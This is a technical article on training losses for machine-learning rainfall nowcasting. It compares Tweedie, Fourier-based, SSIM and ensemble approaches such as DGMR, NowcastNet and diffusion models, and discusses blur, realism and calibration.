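The slope of the expected deviance shows what a network would learn from it:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial f}E[d_p(Y,f)] = \frac{2\,(f-E[Y])}{f^{\,p}}$$

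Among positive forecasts, this is zero only at the mean, as with squared error, whatever the value of $p$ or the shape of the distribution. At $p=1.5$ the deviance simplifies to $4(\sqrt{y}-\sqrt{f})^2/\sqrt{f}$. Using only the squared difference between the square roots would lower the best forecast for the storm cell to 3.6 mm/h, and dividing by $\sqrt{f}$ brings it back to 12 mm/h.

Hunt's other objections do not apply to the ideal forecast. Rain rates are never negative, so their mean can't be either, and the mean fully accounts for the 70% chance of a dry cell. In his experiments, both versions of each model ended in a function that allows only positive output, so negative rain did not affect the comparison.

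The Gaussian argument is stronger when data are limited. Heavy rain varies more than light rain, so a single downpour is weaker evidence of the mean in similar situations than a single light shower is. Squared error ignores this, and a few extreme cases can dominate an update of the network. Tweedie loss divides the influence of each error by $f^{\,p}$, so at $p=1.5$ an error in a cell forecast at 10 mm/h has about a thirtieth of the influence of an equal error in a cell forecast at 1 mm/h. If the variance does grow as $f^{\,p}$, the network needs fewer examples to learn the mean. This weighting is the opposite of a balanced loss's, but the target is still the mean because the weight depends on the forecast and not on the outcome.

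Hunt estimates $p$ from the way the variance of rainfall rises with its mean. He gets 1.18 for five-minute gauge data from Reading, England, between 1.57 and 1.85 for daily totals in several datasets, and values close to 2 for monthly totals. These figures describe rainfall as a whole, but a loss applies to the errors that remain after the network has used the recent maps, and those may follow a different power.

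Hunt's nowcasting test used half-hourly satellite estimates around Kolkata and a ConvLSTM-type network that forecasts one step at a time, using its own output as input for the next. In August 2018, the Tweedie version had a 2% lower MAE in wet cells at the first step and a 16% lower one at the fourth, two hours ahead. It also kept more of the dry cells dry, 91.5% against 89.6% at the first step and 79.1% against 70.1% at the fourth. Improvement in both wet and dry cells is good evidence of better learning, since a loss that merely made the forecasts wetter or drier would normally have improved one and worsened the other. In the heaviest of the three cases he shows, the two versions did about equally well.

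The other test was of downscaling, which fills in detail on a coarse rain map, in the area around Beijing. The Tweedie version caught 60% of the values in the top 1%, while the version it was compared with caught 50%. Other measures barely differed. Hunt gives no false alarm ratio for these extremes, so part of the gain could come from forecasting extremes more often.

Hunt's baseline minimised the root of the mean squared error, which complicates both comparisons. If he took the root batch by batch, as is usual, each batch's influence was divided by its own error, so stormy batches counted for less than they would under MSE. The baseline may therefore have forecast less heavy rain than a network trained on MSE.

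### Squared error on Fourier coefficients

Because blur removes fine detail first, several developers compute the loss on the waves that make up a map instead of on its cells. A Fourier transform turns the map into a set of complex numbers, one for each wave, which hold its amplitude and its phase (the position of its crests). The obvious loss is the squared difference between the forecast coefficients $\hat F_k$ and the observed coefficients $F_k$. But Yan, Foo and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Amplitude and Correlation Loss*, point out that this changes nothing. By Parseval's theorem,

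$$\sum_k |\hat F_k - F_k|^2 = \sum_c (\hat x_c - x_c)^2$$

where $\hat x_c$ and $x_c$ are the forecast and observed values in cell $c$. With other conventions for the transform, one side gains a constant factor. The best forecast is the same blurred mean.

*MambaRain* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents exactly this formula as a spectral loss that reduces blur, and reports a noticeably lower CSI when standard MSE replaces that loss. The constant factor between the two losses can affect training only by changing the size of the steps, and Adam, the paper's training algorithm, largely cancels that effect. The difference in CSI must have another source, such as variation between training runs, settings that suited one version better, or code that differs from the published formula.

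MambaRain's forecasts still look like conditional means. For echoes of at least 20 dBZ in Xinjiang, its POD of 0.44 and FAR of 0.34 imply that the area it forecast was two-thirds the size of the observed area. That is better than the 47% for TrajGRU, an older network trained on MSE, but MambaRain differs in design as well as training loss, and it also receives a map of the terrain.

Qin and colleagues add the absolute difference between Fourier coefficients to MSE, but the forecast that minimises this combined loss has the same weakness as one that minimises MSE alone. If a fine wave could have its crests anywhere, its coefficient is as likely to be positive as negative. The median, which minimises absolute difference, is then zero, so the best forecast leaves the wave out.

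Qin and colleagues' network had a 2.3% lower MSE than the best competitor on the American SEVIR data and a higher CSI at the top threshold, 0.063 against 0.047. But it also receives temperature, humidity and wind forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a global weather network. Removing the three modules that use those forecasts and restore detail raised its MSE from 676.6 to 721.7. The gain therefore more likely comes from better information and design than from the extra loss term, though they did not test the network without that term.

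### Losses that match amplitudes

A loss has to treat amplitude and phase differently if it is to stop the network from damping waves that it cannot place. Yan and colleagues do this with two terms. The Fourier amplitude loss compares only the strengths of the waves:

$$\text{FAL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \left(|\hat F_k|-|F_k|\right)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of coefficients. Moving the whole map sideways leaves this loss unchanged, so a storm in entirely the wrong place can have a perfect value. The Fourier correlation loss therefore supplies the position. It is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of coefficients, and by the same theorem that equals

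$$\text{FCL} = 1-\frac{\sum_c \hat x_c x_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c \hat x_c^2\,\sum_c x_c^2}}$$

The correlation loss would also produce blur if used alone, because the forecast that minimises it is proportional to the average of the possible maps after each has been scaled to the same overall strength. Yan and colleagues start training with the correlation loss, then choose at random between the two losses, using the amplitude loss increasingly often, so the network first learns where the rain goes and then sharpens it.

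The sharpening has a price in squared error. At a scale where forecast and observation have a correlation $r$, keeping the full amplitude instead of the best damped one adds $(1-r)^2$ to the error, as a fraction of the observed variance. With the Australian lifetimes of Foresti and Seed, the errors one hour ahead, in the same unit, would be:

| Wavelength | Correlation | Error with best damping | Error at full amplitude |
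|---|---|---|---|
| 81 km | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 38 km | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 18 km | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.40 |
| 8 km | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.92 |

Restoring the broad rain bands adds almost no error, while restoring the smallest showers nearly doubles their error. A developer can't avoid this with a cleverer formula. Only a higher correlation, which means a better forecast of position, narrows the gap between the errors with and without restoration.

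Yan and colleagues tested the idea on films of handwritten digits that drift across a square and receive a small random push at every step, so that position is the main uncertainty. A ConvLSTM trained on MSE blurred the digits. When it was trained on the two Fourier losses instead, the digits were clear and its FSS rose from 0.61 to 0.82. Its MAE also fell by 8%, though MAE is a lenient test here because training on MSE does not directly minimise absolute error.

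On radar data the same network gave mixed results. The arrows run from MSE training to the Fourier losses. MAE is in thousandths of the full intensity scale, and the pooled CSI uses blocks of 16 by 16 cells:

| Data | MAE | CSI, average over thresholds | Pooled CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVIR (United States) | 26.4 → 27.6 | 0.396 → 0.398 | 0.408 → 0.507 |
| MeteoNet (France) | 6.5 → 6.8 | 0.439 → 0.416 | 0.390 → 0.604 |
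| HKO-7 (Hong Kong) | 30.4 → 29.7 | 0.277 → 0.305 | 0.170 → 0.335 |

The pooled CSI, which is less sensitive to small displacements, rose strongly everywhere. The ordinary CSI, which is calculated cell by cell, hardly changed in the United States and fell in France, where it also fell for the two other networks in the test. Yan and colleagues write that the new loss always improves the skill scores, but their table shows these exceptions. The American and French results are what one would expect if the network now produces realistic storms near the right places but locates them no more accurately. In Hong Kong, the ordinary CSI also rose for all three networks, so the MSE-trained versions had probably left usable information in the maps unused.

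Matching amplitudes also repairs only one kind of blur, and it leaves the blur that comes from uncertain growth and decay. Suppose a forecaster knows where a 40 mm/h storm would be, but the storm has only a 30% chance of existing, and the rest of the map is dry. The amplitude of every wave then has a 30% chance of being the storm's full value and is otherwise zero. The amplitude loss is a squared error, so its best forecast is the average, 30% of the full value, which is a storm of 12 mm/h. This matters for rain because, on continental radar maps, growth and decay contribute more uncertainty than motion does.

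### The double-penalty correction for global forecasts

Subich and colleagues developed a similar loss for global weather, where the assumption of known amplitudes is safer. They argue that an error in the weather at 2,000 km would not much change how much variation there is at 100 km, only where it lies. Their loss keeps the split of squared error into an amplitude part and a position part, but changes the factor in the second:

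$$(a_f-a_o)^2 + 2\max(a_f^2,\,a_o^2)\,(1-c)$$

Here $a_f$ and $a_o$ are the forecast and observed amplitudes at one scale, and $c$ is the coherence. Ordinary squared error has $a_f a_o$ in place of the maximum, so a network can reduce the position error by reducing $a_f$. With the maximum, reducing $a_f$ below $a_o$ leaves the second part of the loss unchanged and increases the first. For an observed amplitude of 1 and a coherence of 0.5, halving the forecast's amplitude lowers the ordinary squared error but raises the new loss from 1 to 1.25.

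The researchers continued training GraphCast with the new loss rather than training a network from scratch. This took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, a small fraction of what such a model normally needs. The retrained model's forecasts were much sharper. Five days ahead, both models placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but only the original made it unrealistically weak. For the tropical cyclones of summer 2022, the original underestimated intensity more as the lead time grew. The retrained model stayed about as close to the observed intensities as the analyses from which its forecasts started, and its position errors were no larger than the original's.

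Subich and colleagues also tested whether the new detail was more than noise by grouping nine forecasts, started 12 hours apart and valid at the same time, into a makeshift ensemble. Retraining improved the ensemble's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) but hardly changed the error of its average. The retrained forecasts therefore carried about as much information as the smooth ones and differed from each other more realistically. A single sharp forecast still incurs the double penalty, but averaging several removes most of it.

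These results don't show how well the method would work on radar rain. Cyclones are large, long-lived and steered by winds that a global model predicts well, so their positions can be forecast accurately enough for a prediction of a strong storm to be useful. Forecasts often can't place a thunderstorm that accurately even an hour ahead. Subich and colleagues also note that their method relies on a transform suited to a whole globe, and that a regional map would need a substitute such as wavelets, which split an image into details of different sizes.

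### Structural similarity

Some losses compare small windows of the map instead of waves. The structural similarity index (SSIM) can counteract blur where rain is certain and only its details are in doubt, because it does not reward damping there. But where the rain itself is uncertain, a flat, dry forecast scores almost 1 if the window stays dry and almost 0 if a storm arrives. A storm forecast at best does the reverse. With a 30% chance of the storm, the dry forecast averages about 0.7 and the storm forecast at most 0.3. MAE leads to a forecast of no rain in this case, and SSIM leads to nearly the same forecast.

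Miralles and colleagues used SSIM in this way in their Nordic network. They trained the single-forecast versions to minimise a mixture of Huber loss, SSIM, and terms for the boundary between wet and dry and for 15-minute totals. For other versions, which produced 15 forecasts from random noise, they replaced the first two terms with the CRPS, computed both on the map and on its Fourier transform. The CRPS versions improved the scores on the radar grid most consistently, including the squared error in wet cells.

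A control experiment makes it harder to credit the improvement to the loss alone. It used the same noise and the same number of forecasts, 15, but applied the single-forecast losses to each. After the researchers shifted each forecast to its best position, the remaining intensity error was 0.57 for the single forecast with satellite data, 0.33 for the control and 0.34 for the CRPS version. The noise or the averaging of several forecasts thus accounts for nearly all of that gain. This error is a root mean squared error over the wet area, so a smoother average of 15 forecasts can lower it even if none of them predicts the storm's intensity better.

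## Forecasting many possible outcomes instead of one

An ensemble replaces the single forecast with a set of maps, called members, each meant to show one possible outcome. For the storm cell with a 30% chance of 40 mm/h, a good ten-member ensemble has about three members with 40 mm/h and seven with no rain. None shows the 12 mm/h that minimises squared error. If the forecaster knows the position of the round 60 mm/h storm only to within 6 km, every member still has a 60 mm/h peak, but in a slightly different place. The differences between members represent the uncertainty, and each map stays sharp.

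The underpass operator can use the share of ensemble members above the flood level as an estimate of the flood probability, and compare it with the cost-loss ratio. A hydrologist can add up the rain over a catchment in each member to get a range of possible totals, which a map of quantiles can't provide. Small ensembles give rough answers, though. If a storm has a 5% chance, an ensemble of eight members misses it about two times in three, and one of 20 members misses it more than a third of the time.

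### The error of a random draw

Let $Y$ be the rain that falls and $Y'$ a member drawn at random from the true conditional distribution. Given the radar maps, the two are independent and have the same mean, so the cross term in the squared difference averages to zero:

$$E[(Y'-Y)^2] = \operatorname{Var}(Y') + \operatorname{Var}(Y) = 2\operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

A single member therefore has twice the expected squared error of the mean. For the storm cell, the two errors are the 672 and 336 found earlier. Half of the 672 comes from not knowing what the storm will do, and the other half comes from the member's own randomness.

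Averaging $K$ members reduces only the second part, leaving an expected squared error of $\operatorname{Var}(Y)(1+1/K)$. That gives 420 for four members and 357 for 16. But the average of many members approaches the conditional mean, so the forecast is blurred again, though its error is low.

Absolute error also favours the smooth forecast. One member has an expected absolute error of 16.8 mm/h, while a dry forecast has 12. An ensemble needs a score that judges all its members together, such as the CRPS, which for members $X$ and $X'$ drawn independently equals

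$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

The first term is the average error of the members, and the second, which is subtracted, measures how much the members differ from each other. For the storm cell, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 16.8 − 8.4 = 8.4. The best single forecast, no rain, scores 12.

In tests of real networks too, those that give a single forecast have lower average error. *FreCast* (2026) reports clear advantages for them in MAE on three radar datasets, although its purpose is to generate realistic echoes. Nagashima, Bannai and colleagues (2026) list published results for the American SEVIR data in *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting*. In these results, DiffCast, which generates its forecasts at random, has an MSE of 560, 62% higher than the 345 of the single-forecast network AlphaPre.

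### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Low error and realism also conflict outside rainfall forecasting, and under error measures other than squared error. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) studied image restoration, such as removing noise from a photograph. They define distortion as the average difference between restored and original images, on any measure, and perceptual quality as how closely the restored images, as a group, resemble real ones.

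They make the second idea precise with an observer who has to tell real images from restored ones. If half the images are real, the observer's best possible success rate is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\, d_{TV}$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical, which leaves the observer guessing, and 1 when they don't overlap. In the storm example, an observer who sees 12 mm/h knows at once that it is a forecast, because that rate never falls.

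Blau and Michaeli prove that, past a certain limit, an algorithm can reduce distortion only by making its images easier to recognise as artificial. This holds for every distortion measure, as long as more than one original could have produced the input. An algorithm that has not reached the limit can still improve in both respects, as some of the networks described earlier did when they captured more heavy rain with a lower squared error.

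A forecast can look realistic without having any skill. Blau and Michaeli point out that an algorithm could get perfect perceptual quality by picking unrelated natural images at random. Similarly, a forecaster could produce realistic rainfall maps by picking old radar maps at random.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the price for squared error. Let $D^*$ be the lowest possible error and $P^*$ the distance between the distribution of minimum-error forecasts and that of real outcomes. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other. The lowest error at a smaller distance $P$ is then

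$$D(P) = D^* + (P^*-P)^2$$

Averaging the best realistic forecast with the mean forecast gets halfway to full realism and adds only a quarter as much expected squared error as full realism would. For the storm cell, this gives forecasts of 26 and 6 mm/h, with an expected squared error of 420. Rain cannot fall at either rate in this example, so being halfway by this distance measure may not mean much to someone issuing a warning.

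Freirich and colleagues also show that a random draw is often not the cheapest realistic forecast. If a component of the map has a Gaussian distribution, the forecaster can restore the minimum-error forecast to full amplitude instead. With the Australian lifetimes of Foresti and Seed, the errors one hour ahead, as fractions of the observed variance, would be:

| Wavelength | Minimum-error forecast restored to full amplitude | Random draw |
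|---|---|---|
| 81 km | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 38 km | 0.62 | 1.05 |
| 18 km | 1.40 | 1.82 |
| 8 km | 1.92 | 2.00 |

Restoring the amplitude is the better way to produce a single realistic map, especially for broad rain bands. But it always produces the same map from the same radar data, so it can't show what else could happen. Each random draw has a larger error because the draws also represent the other possibilities.

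### Why separate probabilities do not make a map

Some networks predict a probability distribution for the rainfall in each cell. Suppose a storm is certain to bring 40 mm/h to one of two neighbouring towns and leave the other dry, and each town is equally likely to be hit. If each town covers 10 by 10 cells, every cell in both towns has a 50% chance of 40 mm/h. If the forecaster draws each cell's rainfall separately from its own distribution, about half the cells in each town will be wet, scattered at random. The resulting map will almost never show a storm over one town and dry weather over the other.

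The error matters to anyone who needs the total rainfall over an area. Each town really has a 50% chance of being wet all over, but in the cell-by-cell draws, the chance that more than three-quarters of a town is wet is less than one in a million.

An ordinary CRPS does not detect the problem because it is calculated one cell at a time. An ensemble that moves the whole storm and an ensemble of scattered maps both have an expected CRPS of 10 mm/h in every cell. The pooled CRPS takes the average or maximum over a block of cells in each member and compares the results with the same quantity in the observed map. For the average over one town, the ensemble that moves the whole storm scores 10, while the scattered maps score about 19.

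Ravuri and colleagues ran into this problem with axial attention, a version of Google's MetNet network that predicts a distribution for each cell. They tried to link the cells with a copula, a method that draws correlated random numbers while preserving each cell's probabilities. The best version used a correlation scale of 25 km in space and 60 minutes in time. Its maps were still physically implausible because the correlations were the same everywhere, whatever the weather, so they used the most likely value in each cell instead.

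### Noise added scale by scale

STEPS, which Bowler, Pierce and Seed published in 2006, builds an ensemble out of S-PROG. After damping each band of wavelengths, it adds random noise in the same band to replace the variation that the damping removed. In a simplified version with one previous state, a band with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $r$ between time steps follows

$$X(t+1) = r\,X(t) + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\varepsilon$$

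where $\varepsilon$ is noise with a variance of 1. The damped part contributes a variance of $r^2$ and the noise contributes $1-r^2$, so the total stays at 1. Broad rain bands keep most of their observed pattern, while small showers soon consist almost entirely of noise. STEPS also varies the motion of the rain, and each member uses different random numbers.

The noise in each band varies smoothly over distances typical of that band, so neighbouring cells get related values and the maps look coherent. But the noise contains no information about where a new storm is likely to form. A network trained on past storms could learn where storms tend to form, and generate different ensemble members for a decaying shower than for a growing one.

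### Adversarial training and DGMR

Ravuri and colleagues at DeepMind and the British Met Office trained such a network, DGMR, with the adversarial method. A generator turns the recent radar maps and a set of random numbers into a forecast. Two other networks, the discriminators, learn to tell its forecasts from real radar data. One classifies single maps, which penalises blur, and the other classifies sequences, which penalises rain that jumps about. The generator learns to produce forecasts they can't distinguish from observations. Different random numbers give different ensemble members.

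Looking realistic was not enough. With the discriminators alone, DGMR was only about as accurate as Eulerian persistence, which leaves the latest map in place. Ravuri and colleagues therefore added a third term that compares the average of six generated forecasts, $\bar f$, with the observed rain $o$ in each cell:

$$\text{average over cells of}\quad w(o)\,\left|\bar f-o\right|,\qquad w(o)=\min(o+1,\,24)$$

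The paper prints the weight with a maximum, but describes it as clipped at 24, which requires a minimum. The term keeps the average of the members close to the observed rain while letting each member stay sharp.

It may also make the members too similar. For the storm cell, it has the same optimum as the earlier weighted MAE, so on its own it is smallest when every member shows the storm or, if the storm's chance is below one in 25, when every member is dry. Because this term pushes the members towards agreement while the discriminators push them towards realistic variety, the proportion of members with a storm need not match its true probability.

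### How DGMR performed on British rain

Ravuri and colleagues trained DGMR on British radar maps from 2016 to 2018, with extra samples of heavy rain, and tested it on maps from 2019. They compared it with pysteps ensembles, axial attention and a U-Net that gives a single forecast.

Ravuri and colleagues trained the U-Net on weighted absolute error rather than plain average error, with weights that rise with the rain rate to a maximum of 24. They left out squared error because adding it made the model more sensitive to radar faults. They also had the U-Net predict all lead times at once instead of feeding its output back in. Its forecasts were still blurred, with an effective resolution of 32 km at 90 minutes on maps with 1 km cells. The effective resolution of axial attention was 16 km, while the power spectra of DGMR and pysteps matched those of the observations. The U-Net's blur agrees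 with the theory that weighting the loss makes a forecast wetter but no sharper. In a case of showers over eastern Scotland, the U-Net spread rain over too large an area and missed its intensity.

DGMR, axial attention and the U-Net all located rain better than pysteps, with a higher CSI at 1, 4 and 8 mm/h. DGMR, pysteps and axial attention had a similar CRPS in single grid cells. In forecasts pooled over blocks of 4 km or more, axial attention had the worst CRPS, as the example of the two towns would suggest, while DGMR and pysteps still scored well. DGMR did better than pysteps on the maximum rain rate within a block.

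They also estimated the forecasts' economic value, using the same cost-loss reasoning as in the underpass example, for 90-minute rainfall totals at three warning levels from the Irish weather service. DGMR, with 20 ensemble members, had the highest value. The U-Net was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it produced only a single forecast.

### What the meteorologists preferred

In the study, 56 Met Office meteorologists ranked forecasts from DGMR, pysteps and axial attention. Each judged 20 different cases, ten with rain above 5 mm/h and ten above 10 mm/h. They saw the forecasts unlabelled and in random order, next to radar maps of the actual rainfall. They ranked DGMR first in 89% of the medium-rain cases and 90% of the heavy-rain cases.

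Ravuri and colleagues interviewed ten of the meteorologists afterwards and concluded that a forecast's resemblance to a radar map had not swayed their choices. The meteorologists said they weighed location, extent, motion and intensity. They criticised pysteps for "positional errors", although its maps are sharp too, and credited axial attention with "good spatial extent", even though they found it "too bland". Those who sometimes preferred another method said that DGMR's heavy rain faded by 90 minutes and that it had trouble with isolated showers.

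The interviews make the simplest version of the worry unlikely but can't rule it out, because people don't always know what influenced them. The ranking is also limited because it left out the U-Net and showed axial attention's forecast as the most likely value in each cell, which isn't meant to form a possible map. The meteorologists compared single maps, so they did not judge how well the ensemble represented uncertainty.

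In *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023) asked 62 Chinese meteorologists to rank their network, NowcastNet, against DGMR, pysteps and PredRNN, an older network that produces blurred forecasts. When the meteorologists could see what had happened, they ranked NowcastNet first in 75.8% of American cases and 67.2% of Chinese ones. When they saw only the earlier radar maps, they ranked it first in 71.9% and 64.4%.

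Without the outcome, the meteorologists could not check accuracy, so they had to choose the forecast that seemed most plausible. Knowing the outcome changed the result by only three or four percentage points. Plausibility may explain most of the preference in both settings, or experienced forecasters may be able to tell from the earlier maps which forecast is likely to be right. The published percentages are not enough to show which explanation is correct, but comparing each meteorologist's choices with an accuracy score for the same cases could.

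### Adding physics to generated forecasts

NowcastNet uses separate networks for coarse and fine scales. The first moves the latest radar map along a learned motion field and adds or removes rain to represent growth and decay, producing a forecast at a scale of about 20 km. The second, trained against a discriminator, uses this forecast and random numbers to generate detail at 1 to 2 km. Zhang and colleagues compare the forecast and observed maps after taking the maximum in windows of 5 by 5 cells, so a storm misplaced by a cell or two adds little to the error. The forecasts reach three hours ahead, and at rates above 16 mm/h they had the best neighbourhood CSI in the tests.

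For one narrow line of storms in the United States, which produced dozens of tornadoes, NowcastNet's forecast kept the line's shape while DGMR's distorted and weakened it. Zhang and colleagues retrained DGMR and ran it to three hours, twice as far as its developers had, so the comparison may understate how well DGMR can perform.

*Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting* (2024), by a group that included river managers, compares NowcastNet with the American physical model HRRR. For rain above 16 mm/h in single cells, the median CSI was 0.30 for NowcastNet and 0.04 for HRRR. But at longer lead times NowcastNet overestimated the total rain over an area, which is a serious fault for someone managing a reservoir. This may be because both of its networks were trained with the same rain weights as DGMR, which favour forecasts above the mean.

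*Nowcast3D* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the full three-dimensional radar echo, on 24 height levels, instead of a flat radar map. One network infers the wind, the local spreading of the rain and its growth or decay, and calculates a single forecast from them. A diffusion model then generates an ensemble around that forecast. In the storm that struck Beijing in late July 2025, Nowcast3D followed the dangerous eastern cell and kept its intensity. SimVP, a network trained to minimise error, quickly weakened the storm, while pysteps and NowcastNet kept it strong but put it in the wrong place.

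In a blind test, 160 meteorologists ranked Nowcast3D first in 57% of cases when they knew the outcome, against 27% for the next best method. When they didn't know the outcome, they ranked Nowcast3D first in 51% of cases. It also had a better CRPS than NowcastNet in a test on the city of Maoming. All the competing methods received only the strongest echo in each vertical column, so Nowcast3D's advantage may come as much from the additional data as from the way it generates ensemble members.

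### Diffusion and flow models

Most recent ensembles come from diffusion models or the closely related flow models. Developers train them by mixing a real future radar sequence $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$,

$$x_\tau = \tau x_1 + (1-\tau)x_0$$

and having the network estimate the clean sequence, or the direction towards it, from the mixture and the past maps. The usual training loss is squared error, the same loss that blurs an ordinary nowcast.

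The result is sharp because the network makes its estimate many times as the noise disappears. In the storm cell example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 40 mm/h. At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and the best estimate is the mean, 12 mm/h. At $\tau = 0.5$, a mixture value of 20 makes the storm a little more likely and raises the estimate to about 17. At $\tau = 0.8$, a value of 32 makes the storm almost certain and the estimate almost 40, while a value near zero gives an estimate near zero. To produce a member, the model starts from fresh noise and moves towards its current estimate in small steps. If it has learned the estimates exactly, 30% of the starting points end with a storm.

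Forecasts become blurry again when the model takes too few steps. When Nagashima and colleagues increased the number of steps in their flow model from one to eight, the MSE rose from 305 to 325, but the CSI for fairly heavy rain improved from 0.159 to 0.190. *Precipitation Downscaling with Spatiotemporal Video Diffusion* (2023) describes the same trade-off between squared error and realism when a model adds detail to coarse rain maps.

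Wiese, Schusterbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Just Weather Scoring*, reduce the number of steps by changing the loss. Their network makes several different estimates from each mixture, and they score these with

$$(1-\tau)\,\text{CRPS} + \tau\,\text{MSE}$$

When the mixture is mostly noise and many outcomes are possible, a spread of estimates scores better on the CRPS than their mean. Near the end, when little uncertainty remains, squared error does no harm. With five steps, this loss improved the CRPS of the finished forecasts from 0.0208 with squared error alone to 0.0183. The largest version reached 0.0175 on SEVIR, the best in the comparison.

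Hybrid models start with a forecast from a network trained to minimise average error. *Diffusion-Based Refinement for Kilometer-Scale Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) explains that in DiffCast and CasCast this network estimates the conditional mean, and a diffusion model then generates the difference between that mean and a possible outcome. Nagashima and colleagues argue that the final forecast keeps the blur of the first. In principle this can be avoided, because adding a correctly drawn difference to the mean gives a correct random draw. But the diffusion model then has to remove the blurred rain as well as add the storm.

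Nagashima and colleagues tested the effect of blur by comparing two methods, adding a generated difference to a starting forecast and giving the generator that forecast only as an input. With AlphaPre's blurred forecast, adding the difference gave a CSI of 0.085 at the highest threshold, and using the forecast only as an input gave 0.089. With the forecast from their own network, which moves the rain and adjusts its intensity, adding gave 0.093 and input only gave 0.091. The blur therefore had a small effect in this test.

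Their results also show what happens when a user reduces an ensemble to one map. The figures are for the highest SEVIR threshold:

| Forecast | POD | FAR | CSI | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPre | 7.3% | 30% | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| One member | 9.3% | 53% | 0.084 | 0.20 |
| Mean of 16 members | 7.3% | 28% | 0.071 | 0.10 |
| Probability-matched mean | 10.7% | 50% | 0.097 | 0.21 |

The plain mean of 16 generated forecasts is almost identical to the forecast from the network trained to minimise average error, as expected from the theory. The probability-matched mean keeps the spatial pattern of the mean map but replaces its values, in order of rank, with values from all 16 forecasts, which restores the peaks.

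Even a single ensemble member predicts heavy rain over only a fifth as much area as was observed. Averaging can't explain this shortfall, because samples from the true distribution would have the right area of heavy rain on average. Better training or a better model design could reduce it.

### Calibration and invented storms

An ensemble is calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. A common test is the rank histogram, which shows how often the observation falls at each rank among the ensemble members. In a calibrated ensemble, every rank is equally likely. If the observation too often lies below or above all the members, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble is overconfident.

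The ensemble of Nagashima and colleagues has such a histogram. The spread of its members is only 0.43 times the root mean squared error of their mean, when the two should be about equal. This explains why its sharpness seemed to add so little error. The mean squared error (MSE) of one member is the MSE of the ensemble mean plus the variance of the members, which here adds only about 18%. In their tests, a single member had an MSE of 367 and a 64-member probability-matched mean had 313, a difference of 17%. In a calibrated ensemble, the MSE of a single member would have been close to double that of the mean.

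Starting from an error-trained forecast can make an ensemble more overconfident. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) presents FREUD, a flow model that uses only radar observations. FREUD's rank histogram was closer to flat than that of the hybrid CasCast, with scores of 0.135 and 0.312 on an index of departure from flatness. When generation started from a partly noised forecast by Earthformer, an error-trained network, FREUD's average CSI rose from 0.386 to 0.446, but its CRPS worsened from 0.0190 to 0.0219. The ensemble members now placed the storm in the same position, which helps if that position is right but omits the alternatives if it is wrong. Wiese and colleagues found the same trade-off in their model.

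A good CRPS doesn't guarantee calibration either. Wiese and colleagues' largest model had the best CRPS, but its index was 0.191, twice that of their much smaller 24-million-parameter version. The smaller version's CRPS was only slightly worse, at 0.0178. Their CRPS also compares single cells, so it doesn't measure whether the rain in each member forms coherent patterns.

Ling and colleagues object that independent members put heavy rain in different places, so averaging them blurs it. In ForeSay, a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text) first writes a description of how the storm will develop. The eight members then share the early steps of generation and differ only in later detail, which reduces the computation from eight times that of one forecast to 5.2 times. The researchers report that the members stay as diverse as independent ones. But if the storm's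 position is uncertain, the members should differ in where they put it, and aligning them risks hiding that uncertainty.

Developers can widen an overconfident ensemble after training the model. Ravuri and colleagues doubled the standard deviation of DGMR's random inputs and multiplied the latest radar maps by a different random factor for each member. This improved calibration, but the meteorologists had judged the uncorrected forecasts, so the version they preferred had the less reliable probabilities.

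Ravuri and colleagues report that heavy rain at long lead times remains difficult to forecast with every method in the DGMR study. Newer models can also miss real rain or predict rain that doesn't occur. Nagashima and colleagues ranked 2,672 heavy-rain cases by how much their model improved on AlphaPre, and AlphaPre did better in 13% of them. In one of those, over north Texas, the generated forecast lost a band of heavy rain that both the radar and AlphaPre showed. In another, it showed a compact storm continuing after the real one had died, while AlphaPre correctly predicted that it would fade.

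If a storm has a 30% chance of happening, three in ten ensemble members should show it, so a member that shows a storm that never happens is not necessarily wrong. The storm becomes misleading when someone treats that single member as the forecast. More than half of the heaviest rain in Nagashima and colleagues' single members was a false alarm, and a viewer cannot tell from one sharp map which storms are likely and which appear in only one member.
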